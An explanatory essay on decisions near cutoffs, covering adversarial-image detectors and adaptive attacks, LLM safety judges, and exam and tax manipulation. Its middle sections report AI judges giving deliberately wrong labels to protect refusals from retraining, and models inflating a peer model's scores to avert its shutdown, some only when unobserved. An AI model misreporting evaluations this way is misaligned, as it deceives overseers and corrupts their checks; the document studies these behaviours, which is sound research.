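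If nearly every ordinary picture lies close to a boundary, a picture that does not is suspicious. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector built on this idea, which applies two tests. The first adds random noise and flags the picture if the classifier's output changes a lot. The second estimates the picture's distance from the boundary and flags it if that distance is too large.

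An ordinary photograph should pass both tests, because the boundary is near but random noise rarely moves the image in the directions that reach it. An altered picture that has only just crossed the boundary should fail the first test, since noise easily pushes it back. If the attacker moves it further past the boundary to make it stable, it should fail the second. Yu and colleagues hoped that attackers could not pass both tests at once.

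In its developers' own tests on ImageNet, the detector was set to flag 10% of ordinary pictures by mistake. It caught at least 68% of altered pictures from attackers who did not know about it, and at least 26% from those who did. Allowing 20% false alarms raised the rate for informed attackers to 49%. This was progress, since an earlier detector had caught almost none of the altered pictures from attackers who allowed for it, but the new detector was still hardly usable in practice. If 100 of 100,000 pictures had been altered, the detector at the 20% setting would have flagged about 49 of them, along with nearly 20,000 ordinary ones.

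Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later overcame this defence and twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. It caught none of the altered pictures once their attack properly accounted for it.

#### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that is reliable against changes of up to size ε can be used to build a classifier that gives the right answer despite changes of up to ε/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right answer.

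Suppose the detector works for a certain picture, and someone has altered the picture by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered version, the classifier uses the label that comes with it, which must be correct. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches every picture within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original picture is within that distance. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is correct, as is the label of any picture the detector accepts within that range.

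Nobody could run such a search in practice, because there are far too many pictures to check. Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. One detector was claimed to succeed 75% of the time against changes of length 2.9. That implies a classifier that is right 75% of the time against changes of half that length, 1.45, when the best known classifier managed 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, so either their inventors had unknowingly made a major advance or the detectors were weaker than they looked. Most of the inventors had not tested their detectors against attackers who knew about the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

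The theorem ties the prospects of good detectors to those of robust classifiers, but it does not prove that good detectors are impossible. It would matter much less if an enormous search could produce robust classifiers that present training methods cannot. Tramèr saw little sign of this, because lack of data seemed to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. The proof also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, so detection can still handle changes twice as large.

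Other detectors have shown the same weakness. One common kind flags an input if the network's internal features for it are too far from those of normal inputs. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), such a detector caught every altered picture when the attackers didn't know about it, but none when they took it into account. Attackers who did so didn't need to make larger changes, and they only had to know what kind of detector was in use. One variant seemed to resist these attacks, but only because it also flagged 77% of ordinary pictures. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, also treats tests against attackers who know about the detector as necessary.

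### Where the comparison with exams holds and breaks

A classifier and a pass mark both turn a continuous score into a category, so a minimal change can flip the outcome for a case near the line. The linear formula applies exactly to both, because an exam is a classifier with equal weights and a nudge over the pass mark is the shortest move across its boundary.

A teacher stops at the pass mark because every extra point is harder to justify than the last. An attacker can usually alter a picture only so much before someone notices, but has little reason to keep the change below that limit. In the example with 10,000 features, suppose nobody would notice a change of 0.03 in each. The attacker can then move the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, which takes a picture from 1 short of the boundary to 2 beyond it. With 100 features, the same limit would allow a move of only 0.3, and the attack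 would fail.

Attackers therefore have no strong reason to stop just past the boundary, so altered pictures won't necessarily cluster there. Attackers are more like the clerk who could enter any exam result with the same effort than the teacher. But fear of re-marking made the clerk stop exactly at the pass mark, while a check that adds random noise gives an attacker a reason to go well beyond the boundary, where the noise is less likely to change the wrong answer.

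A second opinion is also more useful for detecting an altered picture than a nudged exam score. Marking noise hides a one-point nudge, but a person who looks at an altered picture of a whale still sees a whale and knows that "turtle" is wrong. Although the pixels barely change, the wrong label is as obvious as a large shift in an exam score. This kind of case audit fails mainly because operators classify far more pictures than people could check, and running the same classifier again normally gives the same wrong answer. It also fails for pictures that are ambiguous to people, which are much like borderline exam scripts.

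Distribution audits lose most of their power against adversarial examples. New York's teachers left a visible spike because they raised tens of thousands of scores to the same few numbers. An attacker may need only one altered picture to get past a filter, and a single picture doesn't form a distribution. Many attacks would also leave no spike at the boundary if each went a different distance past it.

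Other patterns can still reveal an attack if there are enough inputs to compare. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that compares a set of inputs with a set known to be clean, which is similar to a distribution audit. The detector can help only when an operator has a batch to test, and a few altered inputs in a large batch might not change the batch's statistics much.

The search for an adversarial example may also be detectable. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier often has to send it many slightly different versions of the same picture and watch how its answers change. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for such runs of similar queries. In the paper's tests, an attack designed to avoid this kind of detector succeeded only by adding so much noise that the alteration was no longer small. The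 paper argues, but does not prove, that other attempts to avoid detection would face the same problem. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can search in private and send only the finished picture.

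## How AI judges behave on borderline cases

When a language model has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model then uses those probabilities to choose one word. When a case is near the judge's cutoff, this step can produce either answer.

### From probabilities to one word

Several tokens can express the same verdict, since a model may write "unsafe" with or without a capital letter. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the tokens on each side. Their judges say yes or no to whether an answer is correct, but the same formula works for a safety judge:

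p(unsafe) = U / (U + S)

Here U is the total probability of the tokens that mean "unsafe", and S is the total for "safe".

Suppose a judge gives 0.30 to "unsafe", 0.14 to "Unsafe", 0.34 to "safe" and 0.06 to "Safe", with the remaining 0.16 spread over other tokens. A program that adds up the variants of each word gets a p(unsafe) of 0.44/0.84, or about 0.52, and returns "unsafe" if its cutoff is 0.5. A program that takes the most likely token returns "safe". A program that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities may return different verdicts on different runs. All of these methods are in ordinary use. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes safety judges that add up the variants, while *TWGuard* (2026) takes the probability of the first token that Llama Guard, Meta's safety judge, produces.

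A judge's one-word verdict doesn't show how far the score was from the threshold. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both come out as "unsafe", and a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't change the verdict, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses it. Gulati and Wunder call the verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the score. Suppose a judge passes 900 answers and an operator has time to check 50 of them. The operator can read the 50 that came closest to failing if the scores are available, but has to pick 50 at random if only the verdicts are.

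Some systems keep the score and use it to decide which cases need review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter that refuses any Bangla prompt whose probability of being unsafe is at least 0.43. It sends lower-scoring prompts for review if no category has a probability above 0.55.

Even the probability is an incomplete measure of the margin. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations at the moment of the verdict and compared it with the judge's own score. When a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the classifier found more of the errors in all six settings, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. The score is even less informative if the judge writes out its reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that the verdict token then copies a decision already reached in the text, so the final word could have a probability of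 0.99 even after several paragraphs of reasoning that switched between verdicts. As with image classifiers, a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is hard to flip.

### A note about consequences

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdict depends on what will happen to the model it is judging. They fixed 1,520 responses in advance and had three judges label each one four times, for 18,240 judgments in total. The first time, the instructions told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. The other three times, they also included a short note about one possible consequence: retraining for models with consistently low scores, permanent shutdown for such models, or release to millions of users for models with high scores.

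The judges assessed good answers, refusals, plainly harmful answers and ambiguous answers, such as one that explained which household chemicals react with each other but left out the safety advice. Their verdicts changed most on the ambiguous answers. The table shows the percentage of these that each judge called unsafe, for requests from two collections of safety tests, HarmBench and WildGuard.

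| Requests | Judge | No note | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| WildGuard | Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
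| WildGuard | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

The largest drop on these two collections, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came with the note about wide release and means that DeepSeek-R1 let through about 15 more of the 150 ambiguous answers. Gupta and colleagues had expected this note to make judges stricter, because a harmful model would reach more people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a habit of avoiding conflict in the judge. A simpler explanation may be that the judge favours the model under evaluation, which would make it lenient every time because a high score leads to the better outcome for that model in all three notes. A note that attached a bad outcome to high scores could separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

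#### Why the ambiguous answers moved most

How often judges called an answer unsafe had the most room to change for ambiguous answers. Judges almost never called refusals unsafe to begin with, so that rate could hardly fall. The results therefore don't by themselves show that judges are easier to sway when they are unsure.

Suppose every response has a hidden score, the scores for each type of response follow a bell curve, and the retraining note lowers every score by the same fraction of a standard deviation. The note would have to lower scores by 0.16 standard deviations to reduce Qwen2.5-72B's figure for ambiguous HarmBench answers from 38.7% to 32.7%. The same shift would reduce the figure for good answers from 10.0% to about 7.5% and for plainly harmful ones from 96.0% to 94.4%. The actual figures were 7.3% and 94.7%.

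So this judge may have become more lenient towards all answers by the same amount, with the ambiguous ones moving most because more of them lay just past the cutoff. The match is closer than should be expected, since a single response changes the figure by 0.7 points. DeepSeek-R1 fits this explanation less well. Its figure for plainly harmful answers fell by 3.7 points under the retraining note, about half of what an equal shift would produce, so it may have been harder to sway on clear cases. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the judges' probabilities, and so could not measure changes too small to flip a verdict.

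#### How consistent the leniency was

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety collections went in the lenient direction, but this count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. In their detailed tables, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Six of the 10 unchanged comparisons involved refusals that Qwen2.5-72B had never labeled unsafe, so no note could have made its verdicts on them more lenient.

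Nearly all the evidence comes from HarmBench, where 30 figures fell and 3 rose. On WildGuard, 16 fell and 13 rose, about what chance would produce. The average fall was 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. The HarmBench count is weaker evidence than it looks, because each figure without a note is the baseline for three comparisons. A single baseline that was too high by chance could produce three falls.

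The third collection, MT-Bench, contains general questions rather than safety tests. On these questions, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient towards flawed answers, by 4.3 to 12.5 points. But they also called refusals unsafe more often under every note, by up to 11.3 points, which a simple bias towards leniency would not produce.

Another weakness is that the experiment had no neutral note. The added text began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and announced a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision, any of which might affect a judge whatever consequences the note described. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, show that wording alone can change judges' verdicts. They ran identical prompts three times to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording, then reworded the safety policy without altering its meaning. Rewording reversed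 up to 9.1% more verdicts than repetition did. Those reversals went in both directions, whereas Gupta and colleagues report net changes, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, it is hard to be confident that an average shift of two or three points came from the meaning of the notes.

Weng and colleagues also found instability on clear cases. They called a case ambiguous if its human label depended on whether the labellers applied a strict or a lenient standard. Between 18% and 43% of the reversals they observed happened on clear cases, after rewordings that should have made no difference. Half of their main sample was clear, compared with about 90% of the full dataset. If each kind of case reversed at the same rate in the full dataset as in the sample, most reversals would be on clear cases.

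AI judges respond to substantive changes in policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". The person who writes the policy can therefore move the judge's hidden cutoff a long way without specifying a numerical threshold.

Extra context does not always make judges lenient. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt suggested a verdict in advance to judges assessing the work of AI agents. On four of the five datasets, a claim that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a claim that it had succeeded. A claim about the work swayed the judges more than a request to check it did, particularly if the claim seemed to come from an expert.

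#### The silent reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs that the model had noticed the consequences of its verdict, such as "retrain", "decommission" and "my verdict will". They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that nobody could detect the bias by reading the model's reasoning.

The search's count of zero is surprising, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which would normally appear at least a few times in thousands of discussions of harmful answers, some of them about chemicals. A fault in the search or in the saved text could also produce a zero. Even if the search worked, it would have missed any sentence that referred to the consequences in other words.

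### Clear cases and stronger judges

The three judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on leading commercial models, which found much larger effects in cases where the right answer was clear.

The judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an operator's instruction to help with either experiments meant to distress AI models or mass surveillance. They had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, which it plainly had not, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Another version reversed the consequence, so that the "compliant" label would discourage such refusals, and a third left the consequence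 out.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the correct label would train away the refusals. The figure fell to 16.7% with the consequence reversed and to 27.8% with it left out. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut wrong labels from 74.4% to 3.3%. This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment because both versions contained a sentence about training and differed only in the direction of the consequence. The judges often mentioned the consequence explicitly in their reasoning. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge wrote that the correct label would push future models towards "blindly obeying operators".

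Judges from other companies gave the wrong label much less often, in 1% to 14% of calls. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower rates don't show that these judges are more reliable in general.

The facts in these transcripts were clear, but the rule left room for interpretation. Several judges argued that a model which refuses a harmful order is complying with a higher instruction. When the researchers ruled out this reading by defining any refusal as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, though it also declined to give a usable label in most calls. A case can therefore be borderline because of the rule's wording, even if everyone agrees on what happened.

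### Scoring a peer against a shutdown cutoff

In one task from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) had AI models score 20 pieces of another model's work against a benchmark. The scoring model knew that the other model would face shutdown if its work scored below a threshold, and the researchers had designed the work to fail. The scoring model also had a record of its past dealings with this "peer", which described the peer as cooperative, middling or uncooperative.

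Models inflated a peer model's scores to keep it above the threshold without being asked to protect it, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the research centre behind the work. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that a model learned about its relationship with the peer from documents it read during the task. Across all the experiments, models protected uncooperative peers too, though less often than cooperative ones.

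Fortune also reports that some models altered scores only when they thought nobody was watching. A case audit that the judge can anticipate would therefore find accurate marks. English exam boards avoid this problem by hiding the answers they use to check examiners among the examiners' ordinary work.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer, and found the same direction in most cases. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again, so Google may have altered the model.

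The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested this way showed no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI. This counts against the idea that AI models are loyal to other AIs. It also resembles the case of the New York teachers, who seem to have wanted to spare students the consequences of failing, but the comparison is limited because Berkeley RDI uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and makes no claim about what the models intend.

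These experiments also don't show that AI judges nudge scores by small amounts. Work designed to fail may fall well short of the threshold, and a model that passes it is more like a clerk who enters a false mark than a teacher who finds one more point in an essay. Some of the work was maths and factual questions, where a second marker could easily show that a passing score was wrong.

The results suggest that some models act as if a pass for the peer were worth something, which corresponds to β in the teacher's choice. They provide little evidence about whether a larger falsification deters a model more, which corresponds to the cost c(Δ). To find out, researchers would have to vary how far the peer falls short of passing. If models readily passed a peer that was 2 points short but not one that was 20 points short, they would have a manipulable range like the teachers'.

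### When the choice of judge matters more than any nudge

A judge can also move cases across a cutoff without any motive, just by being strict. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges score the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. The exam rates five skills in steps of 40 points, up to a total of 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, scored the essays 30 points above the human marks, while the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. Switching from Llama 3.3 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would therefore lower an essay's score by 219 points on average.

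The usual check on an AI judge, the correlation between its scores and human scores, would not have revealed this. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve. Correlation measures whether two markers put essays in a similar order with similar spacing, so it stays the same if one marker takes 219 points off every essay. Suppose one judge gives three essays 700, 600 and 500, and another gives them 481, 381 and 281. Their scores are perfectly correlated, but with a pass mark of 600 the first judge passes two essays and the second passes none.

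Suppose the lenient judge's scores for 10,000 essays follow a bell curve with a mean of 650 and a standard deviation of 150. At a pass mark of 600, about 63% pass. If the operator switches to a judge that scores every essay 219 points lower, only 13% pass. Half of all results change, because every essay that had passed by less than 219 points now fails. A manipulator who added 40 points, one step on one skill, to every essay that needed it would change only about 9.5% of results, because only essays within 40 points of passing would be affected.

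At a cutoff of 600, 56% of the real essays passed on the human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's average severity from 100 human-marked essays and corrected for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

The human marks are an imperfect standard because they came from essay-correction websites that did not record who marked each essay. The 219-point gap does not depend on those marks, because it is a difference between the AI judges. Two trained people marked a second set of essays, in English. Their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

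An update to the same judge can have a similar effect. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to its successor. A school that updated its judge between two years could see results fall or rise sharply even if its students wrote equally well in both. The judges also became harsher as the essays got better in two of the four groups of English essays, and more lenient in another. A judge's average severity may therefore be a poor guide to its severity near the cutoff.

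A distribution audit misses a severe or lenient judge, just as it misses teachers who are equally generous at every score. Running the same judge again doesn't help. Sunkavalli found that repeated scores were consistent but no closer to the human marks, so a second reading would tend to repeat the first error. A developer could exploit this by trying several judges and keeping the most lenient one, which would raise the pass rate without anyone changing a score. The audit shows how much developers could gain this way, but not whether they do it.

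### When no cutoff works

If a judge's only fault is that it scores too harshly, the operator can compensate by lowering the cutoff. This works only to the extent that the judge ranks cases in the right order. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that some safety judges barely do so on unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 answers that AI models had given to harmful requests. Many of the answers came from models, or from attempts to bypass safeguards, unlike any in the judges' original tests. Judges that had agreed well with people in those tests performed close to chance on average on the new answers.

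Changing the cutoff did not repair the judges, and a measure called AUROC shows why. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5. On one model's answers, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method of attack. At any cutoff, a judge that guesses typically flags the same share of harmful answers as harmless ones. If the operator raises the cutoff until such a judge flags 10% of the harmless answers instead of 80%, the share of harmful answers it catches also falls from 80% to 10%.

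These results come from hard cases. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. The same judges would score much better on ordinary traffic. But the flagged answers matter most when researchers want to know whether an attack worked. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

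When an AI judge cannot rank cases, a score's distance from the cutoff does not help locate errors. A near miss deserves a second look on an exam, or when a judge ranks cases well but is too strict. If the judge is close to guessing, a harmful answer is as likely to score far below the cutoff as just below it, so an operator who reviews only the near misses will find no more errors than one who picks cases at random.

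## Changing the rule so that a nudge gains less

Audits look for manipulation that has already happened. An institution can also change its decision rule so that a nudge achieves less, or so that fewer people can give one. These changes also have drawbacks, some of which affect people who never manipulated anything.

### Smaller steps in consequences

With a single pass mark, a student on 65 gets the full benefit of passing and a student on 64 gets none. An exam board could instead let the benefit build up gradually, perhaps as partial credit towards a diploma. In the earlier example, the teacher gains 25 from a pass and loses Δ² by adding Δ points. Suppose the 25 now builds up by 2.5 per point between scores of 60 and 70. The teacher gains 2.5 and loses 1 by adding the first point, but would gain 2.5 and lose a further 3 by adding a second. The teacher therefore adds only one point to each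 score from 60 to 69.

If 200 students earn each score, teachers now raise 2,000 students instead of 1,000, but by one point each instead of an average of three. Each point is worth a tenth of a pass, so together they equal 200 undeserved passes instead of 1,000. The excess of scores also shrinks, from 1,000 at 65 to 200 at 70. If the benefit built up over 30 points, each point would be worth too little to justify adding even one, so teachers would add none.

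Economists call a jump in the payoff a *notch* and a change in its slope a *kink*. Pakistan's income tax used to have notches, because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income instead of only the part above the threshold. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, so one more rupee of income added about 7,500 rupees of tax. Someone who earned 305,000 took home less than someone who earned 300,000.

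Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found that self-employed taxpayers clustered just below these thresholds, and that larger jumps attracted more of them. The cluster at 300,000 rupees was bigger than the one at 200,000, where the rate rose by only 1 point. Nobody benefits from an income just above a threshold, yet 50 to 80% of the self-employed people who would have been there without the rate jump stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to inattention, misunderstanding and the difficulty of changing one's income.

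In 2008, the government let wage earners choose a second way of calculating their tax, under which the tax rose steeply above each threshold but did not jump. Anyone who picked the cheaper calculation faced only changes of slope. The clusters at the old thresholds disappeared, apart from a very small one at 500,000 rupees, where a separate filing rule still applied. Little or no clustering appeared at the new thresholds. This is good evidence that the jumps had caused the clusters, but weaker evidence that changes of slope are harmless. The data cover only the first year of a complicated system, and about a fifth of the people who would have saved money with the new calculation still used the old one.

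Companies in the same country did cluster at a change of slope. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* describes a rule under which most companies paid 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover, so the tax does not jump at that point. But a company above it saves 35 rupees of tax for every 100 rupees of profit it hides, until its reported profits fall to 1.43% of turnover and hiding more saves nothing. Companies clustered sharply at 1.43%. The cluster vanished in 2008, when the turnover tax lapsed for a year, and moved to 2.86% in 2010, after the government doubled the turnover rate.

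The difference probably depends on how much the incentive changes and how easily people can adjust the figure. Companies reported their own profits and had little to fear from auditors, while employers report most wages directly to the tax authority. An exam board that replaced its pass mark with a short, steep ramp might therefore still see scores pile up at the top of the ramp.

Many decisions also cannot be divided into steps. A college, for example, either admits a student or does not. Where steps are possible, the remaining manipulation is spread over a wide range of scores in small additions, which are harder to see in a distribution.

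### Hidden and random cutoffs

A teacher who knows that the pass mark is 65 can add exactly the points a student needs to pass. If the board instead draws the pass mark at random after the marking, and teachers know only the range, an extra point improves a student's odds but doesn't guarantee a pass.

If the range is 62 to 68, each point within it raises the chance of passing by one seventh, which is worth about 3.6 to the teacher. The teacher adds two points to scores of 61 to 66 and one point to a 67. If the range is only 64 to 66, each point within it is worth 8.3. The teacher then raises scores of 62, 63, 64 and 65 to 66, the lowest score that is sure to pass, and raises a 61 to 65.

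| Pass mark | Students raised | Average points added | Largest pile of extra scores | Extra passes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65, known in advance | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1,000 at 65 | 1,000 |
| Drawn from 64 to 66 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 800 at 66 | about 730 |
| Drawn from 62 to 68 | 1,400 | 1.9 | 400 at 68 | about 370 |

A little uncertainty mostly moves the pile up by a point. It also leads to more points being added for safety. A student on 64 now gets two extra points instead of one, and a student on 65, who used to need none, gets one. The wider range spreads the manipulation out and cuts the number of extra passes by almost two thirds. But even with no manipulation, it gives some students the wrong result. A student on 65 fails whenever the board draws 66, 67 or 68, which happens three times in seven, and a student on 64 passes three times in seven.

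If the board draws a separate pass mark for each student, two students with the same score can get different results. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, point out that the law may forbid this. Drawing one pass mark for everyone each year avoids the problem within that year without changing the odds teachers face. But students who score 65 may then pass one year and fail the next, which is little fairer to those who fail.

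Braverman and Garg nevertheless find a strong argument for randomness. In one of their examples, people score from 1 to 100 and those on 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point takes effort equal to a third of that. A fixed cutoff at 52 classifies everyone correctly, because people on 50 and 51 move up to 52, while someone on 49 would need effort equal to the full value of acceptance. But the people on 50 and 51 have to put effort into raising their scores even though they are already qualified.

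Suppose the institution instead accepts a third of the people on 49, two thirds of those on 50 and everyone on 51 or above. One more point adds at most a third to the chance of acceptance, which exactly equals the effort it takes, so nobody manipulates. With one person at each score, the fixed cutoff wastes effort worth 1, while the random rule makes two thirds of a mistake on average. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the most efficient random rule gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

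The institution also has to commit to the random rule. Once nobody manipulates, it could avoid those mistakes by switching to a plain cutoff at 50, but people who expect the switch will start manipulating again. Competition makes the commitment harder to keep, because a single college gains little by sticking to a random rule for the good of all colleges. Braverman and Garg suggest giving the institution a deliberately blurred score instead. The institution cannot easily switch back to the exact score, because it never had it. In some of their examples, the blur makes decisions more accurate and also fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can manipulate.

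Randomness deters people only if manipulation takes money or effort. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* assumes that people can make any change within their reach without either, so they will manipulate for even slightly better odds. In that model, the institution does better if it announces the rule it has drawn before each person responds. If it keeps the draw secret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule may keep growing in proportion to the number of people it judges. If it announces the draw, the excess per person can shrink towards zero. Even then, when a perfect rule exists, choosing rules at random improves on the guarantees for non-random choices only over a limited number of decisions.

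An institution can also use a fixed cutoff and keep it secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies people who act on their beliefs about such a rule. In one of its examples, an unqualified applicant can pass for a qualified one at a cost of 0.75, and acceptance is worth 1. The applicant manipulates if the rule is public, but not if they think there is only an even chance that the institution uses it, because the expected gain of 0.5 is then less than the cost.

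Secrecy can hurt deserving students if the institution has already raised the cutoff to allow for manipulation, because teachers who don't know the real cutoff will leave some of those students below it. Cohen and colleagues show that the best policy may be to reveal part of the rule, so that qualified people learn enough to pass and unqualified people do not. In general, though, working out how much to reveal is computationally intractable.

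A fixed secret cutoff may not stay secret either. A developer who could freely vary an answer's score and see each verdict would need at most seven tries to find an AI evaluator's cutoff on a 100-point scale, by halving the remaining range each time. Redrawing the cutoff for every answer would prevent this search, but answers with the same score could then receive different verdicts.

### A band with no verdict

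An institution can also decline to decide close cases. For example, an exam board could pass students who score 70 or more, fail those who score 60 or less, and send everyone in between for further assessment.

In October 2025, *When In Doubt, Abstain* analysed such bands for people whose cost of manipulation rises with the square of the distance, like the teacher's. Manipulation pays only within a distance K of the band's upper edge, where

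K = 1/√γ

and γ (gamma) is the cost of moving by one unit, as a share of what acceptance is worth. Everyone within that distance moves exactly to the edge. In the exam example, the first point costs 1 and a pass is worth 25, so γ is 0.04 and K is 5.

Teachers therefore raise scores between 65 and 69 to 70. They don't raise a 64 to 70 because a pass isn't worth that large a change, so every student who passes outright deserves to. Students who score 61 to 64 go for further assessment. So does a student with a 67 whose teacher is honest, who would fail if the pass mark were raised to 70.

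In the paper's simplest case, if a referral causes less than half as much loss as a wrong decision, the best band extends a distance K on each side of the cutoff. If a referral causes a fifth as much loss as a wrong decision, this band reduces the institution's total loss by 80%. If a referral causes more than half as much, the best band is half as wide and reduces the total loss by half. These figures assume that the institution knows K and that scores are spread evenly.

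The band moves the manipulation to its upper edge, so a distribution audit would now find the cluster of scores at 70 instead of 65. The students in that cluster deserved to pass, but they needed a teacher's help to pass without a referral.

The paper's analysis treats a referral as worthless to the person referred, so the lower edge of the band causes no trouble. For a failing student, however, a referral is a second chance. Suppose that the further assessment passes 40% of the students it covers, whatever their scores. Moving a student from 60 to 61 is then worth 10 to the teacher, and moving one from inside the band to 70 is worth the other 15. Either gain is enough to justify adding up to three points, so teachers raise scores of 58, 59 and 60 to 61, and scores of 67, 68 and 69 to 70. The board now has 600 extra scores at 61 and another 600 at 70, instead of one pile of 1,000, and no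 student gets more than three extra points.

The harm done by pushing students up to 61 depends on the further assessment. If it reliably identifies who deserves to pass, a student on 58 gains nothing by reaching it, so the teacher has no reason to help. If another marker only rereads the same script, the result is subject to the same marking noise and the student may pass by luck. The band therefore works best when the further assessment uses new evidence, such as coursework or an interview.

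The option of using a band cannot hurt an institution that chooses the width optimally, since it can set the width to zero. But a band can increase manipulation when manipulating is very easy. If reaching the upper edge is worthwhile even for people at the bottom of the scale, all of them do it, and a wider band only makes them go further.

### Watching people or replacing them

An institution can also keep the cutoff unchanged and monitor the people who have discretion over the scores, or remove that discretion, as New York did when it moved marking out of students' own schools.

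Romania used monitoring to combat cheating on the Baccalaureate, an exam at the end of high school that heavily influences university admission. In *Fighting Corruption in Education*, Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut describe two kinds of bribe that were common before 2011. Students in an exam room pooled money for the supervisors, who then let everyone cheat, and richer students also paid examiners privately for higher scores. After a scandal in 2010, the government threatened corrupt teachers with prison and cheating students with a ban on retaking the exam. In 2011, 25 of the country's 42 counties also put cameras in their exam centres, and the rest followed in 2012.

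Borcan and colleagues compared counties before and after they installed cameras, and estimate that the cameras lowered a student's chance of passing by 9.5 percentage points, on top of any effect of the threats. Counties chose whether to install cameras in 2011, and those that did not were poorer on average, so the researchers allowed each county its own trend. They found no similar fall in an oral exam in the same subject, which no longer counted towards the result. In neighbouring Moldova, the pass rate fell from above 90% to 88.3% after the government threatened punishment, and then to 68.3% when it added cameras a year later.

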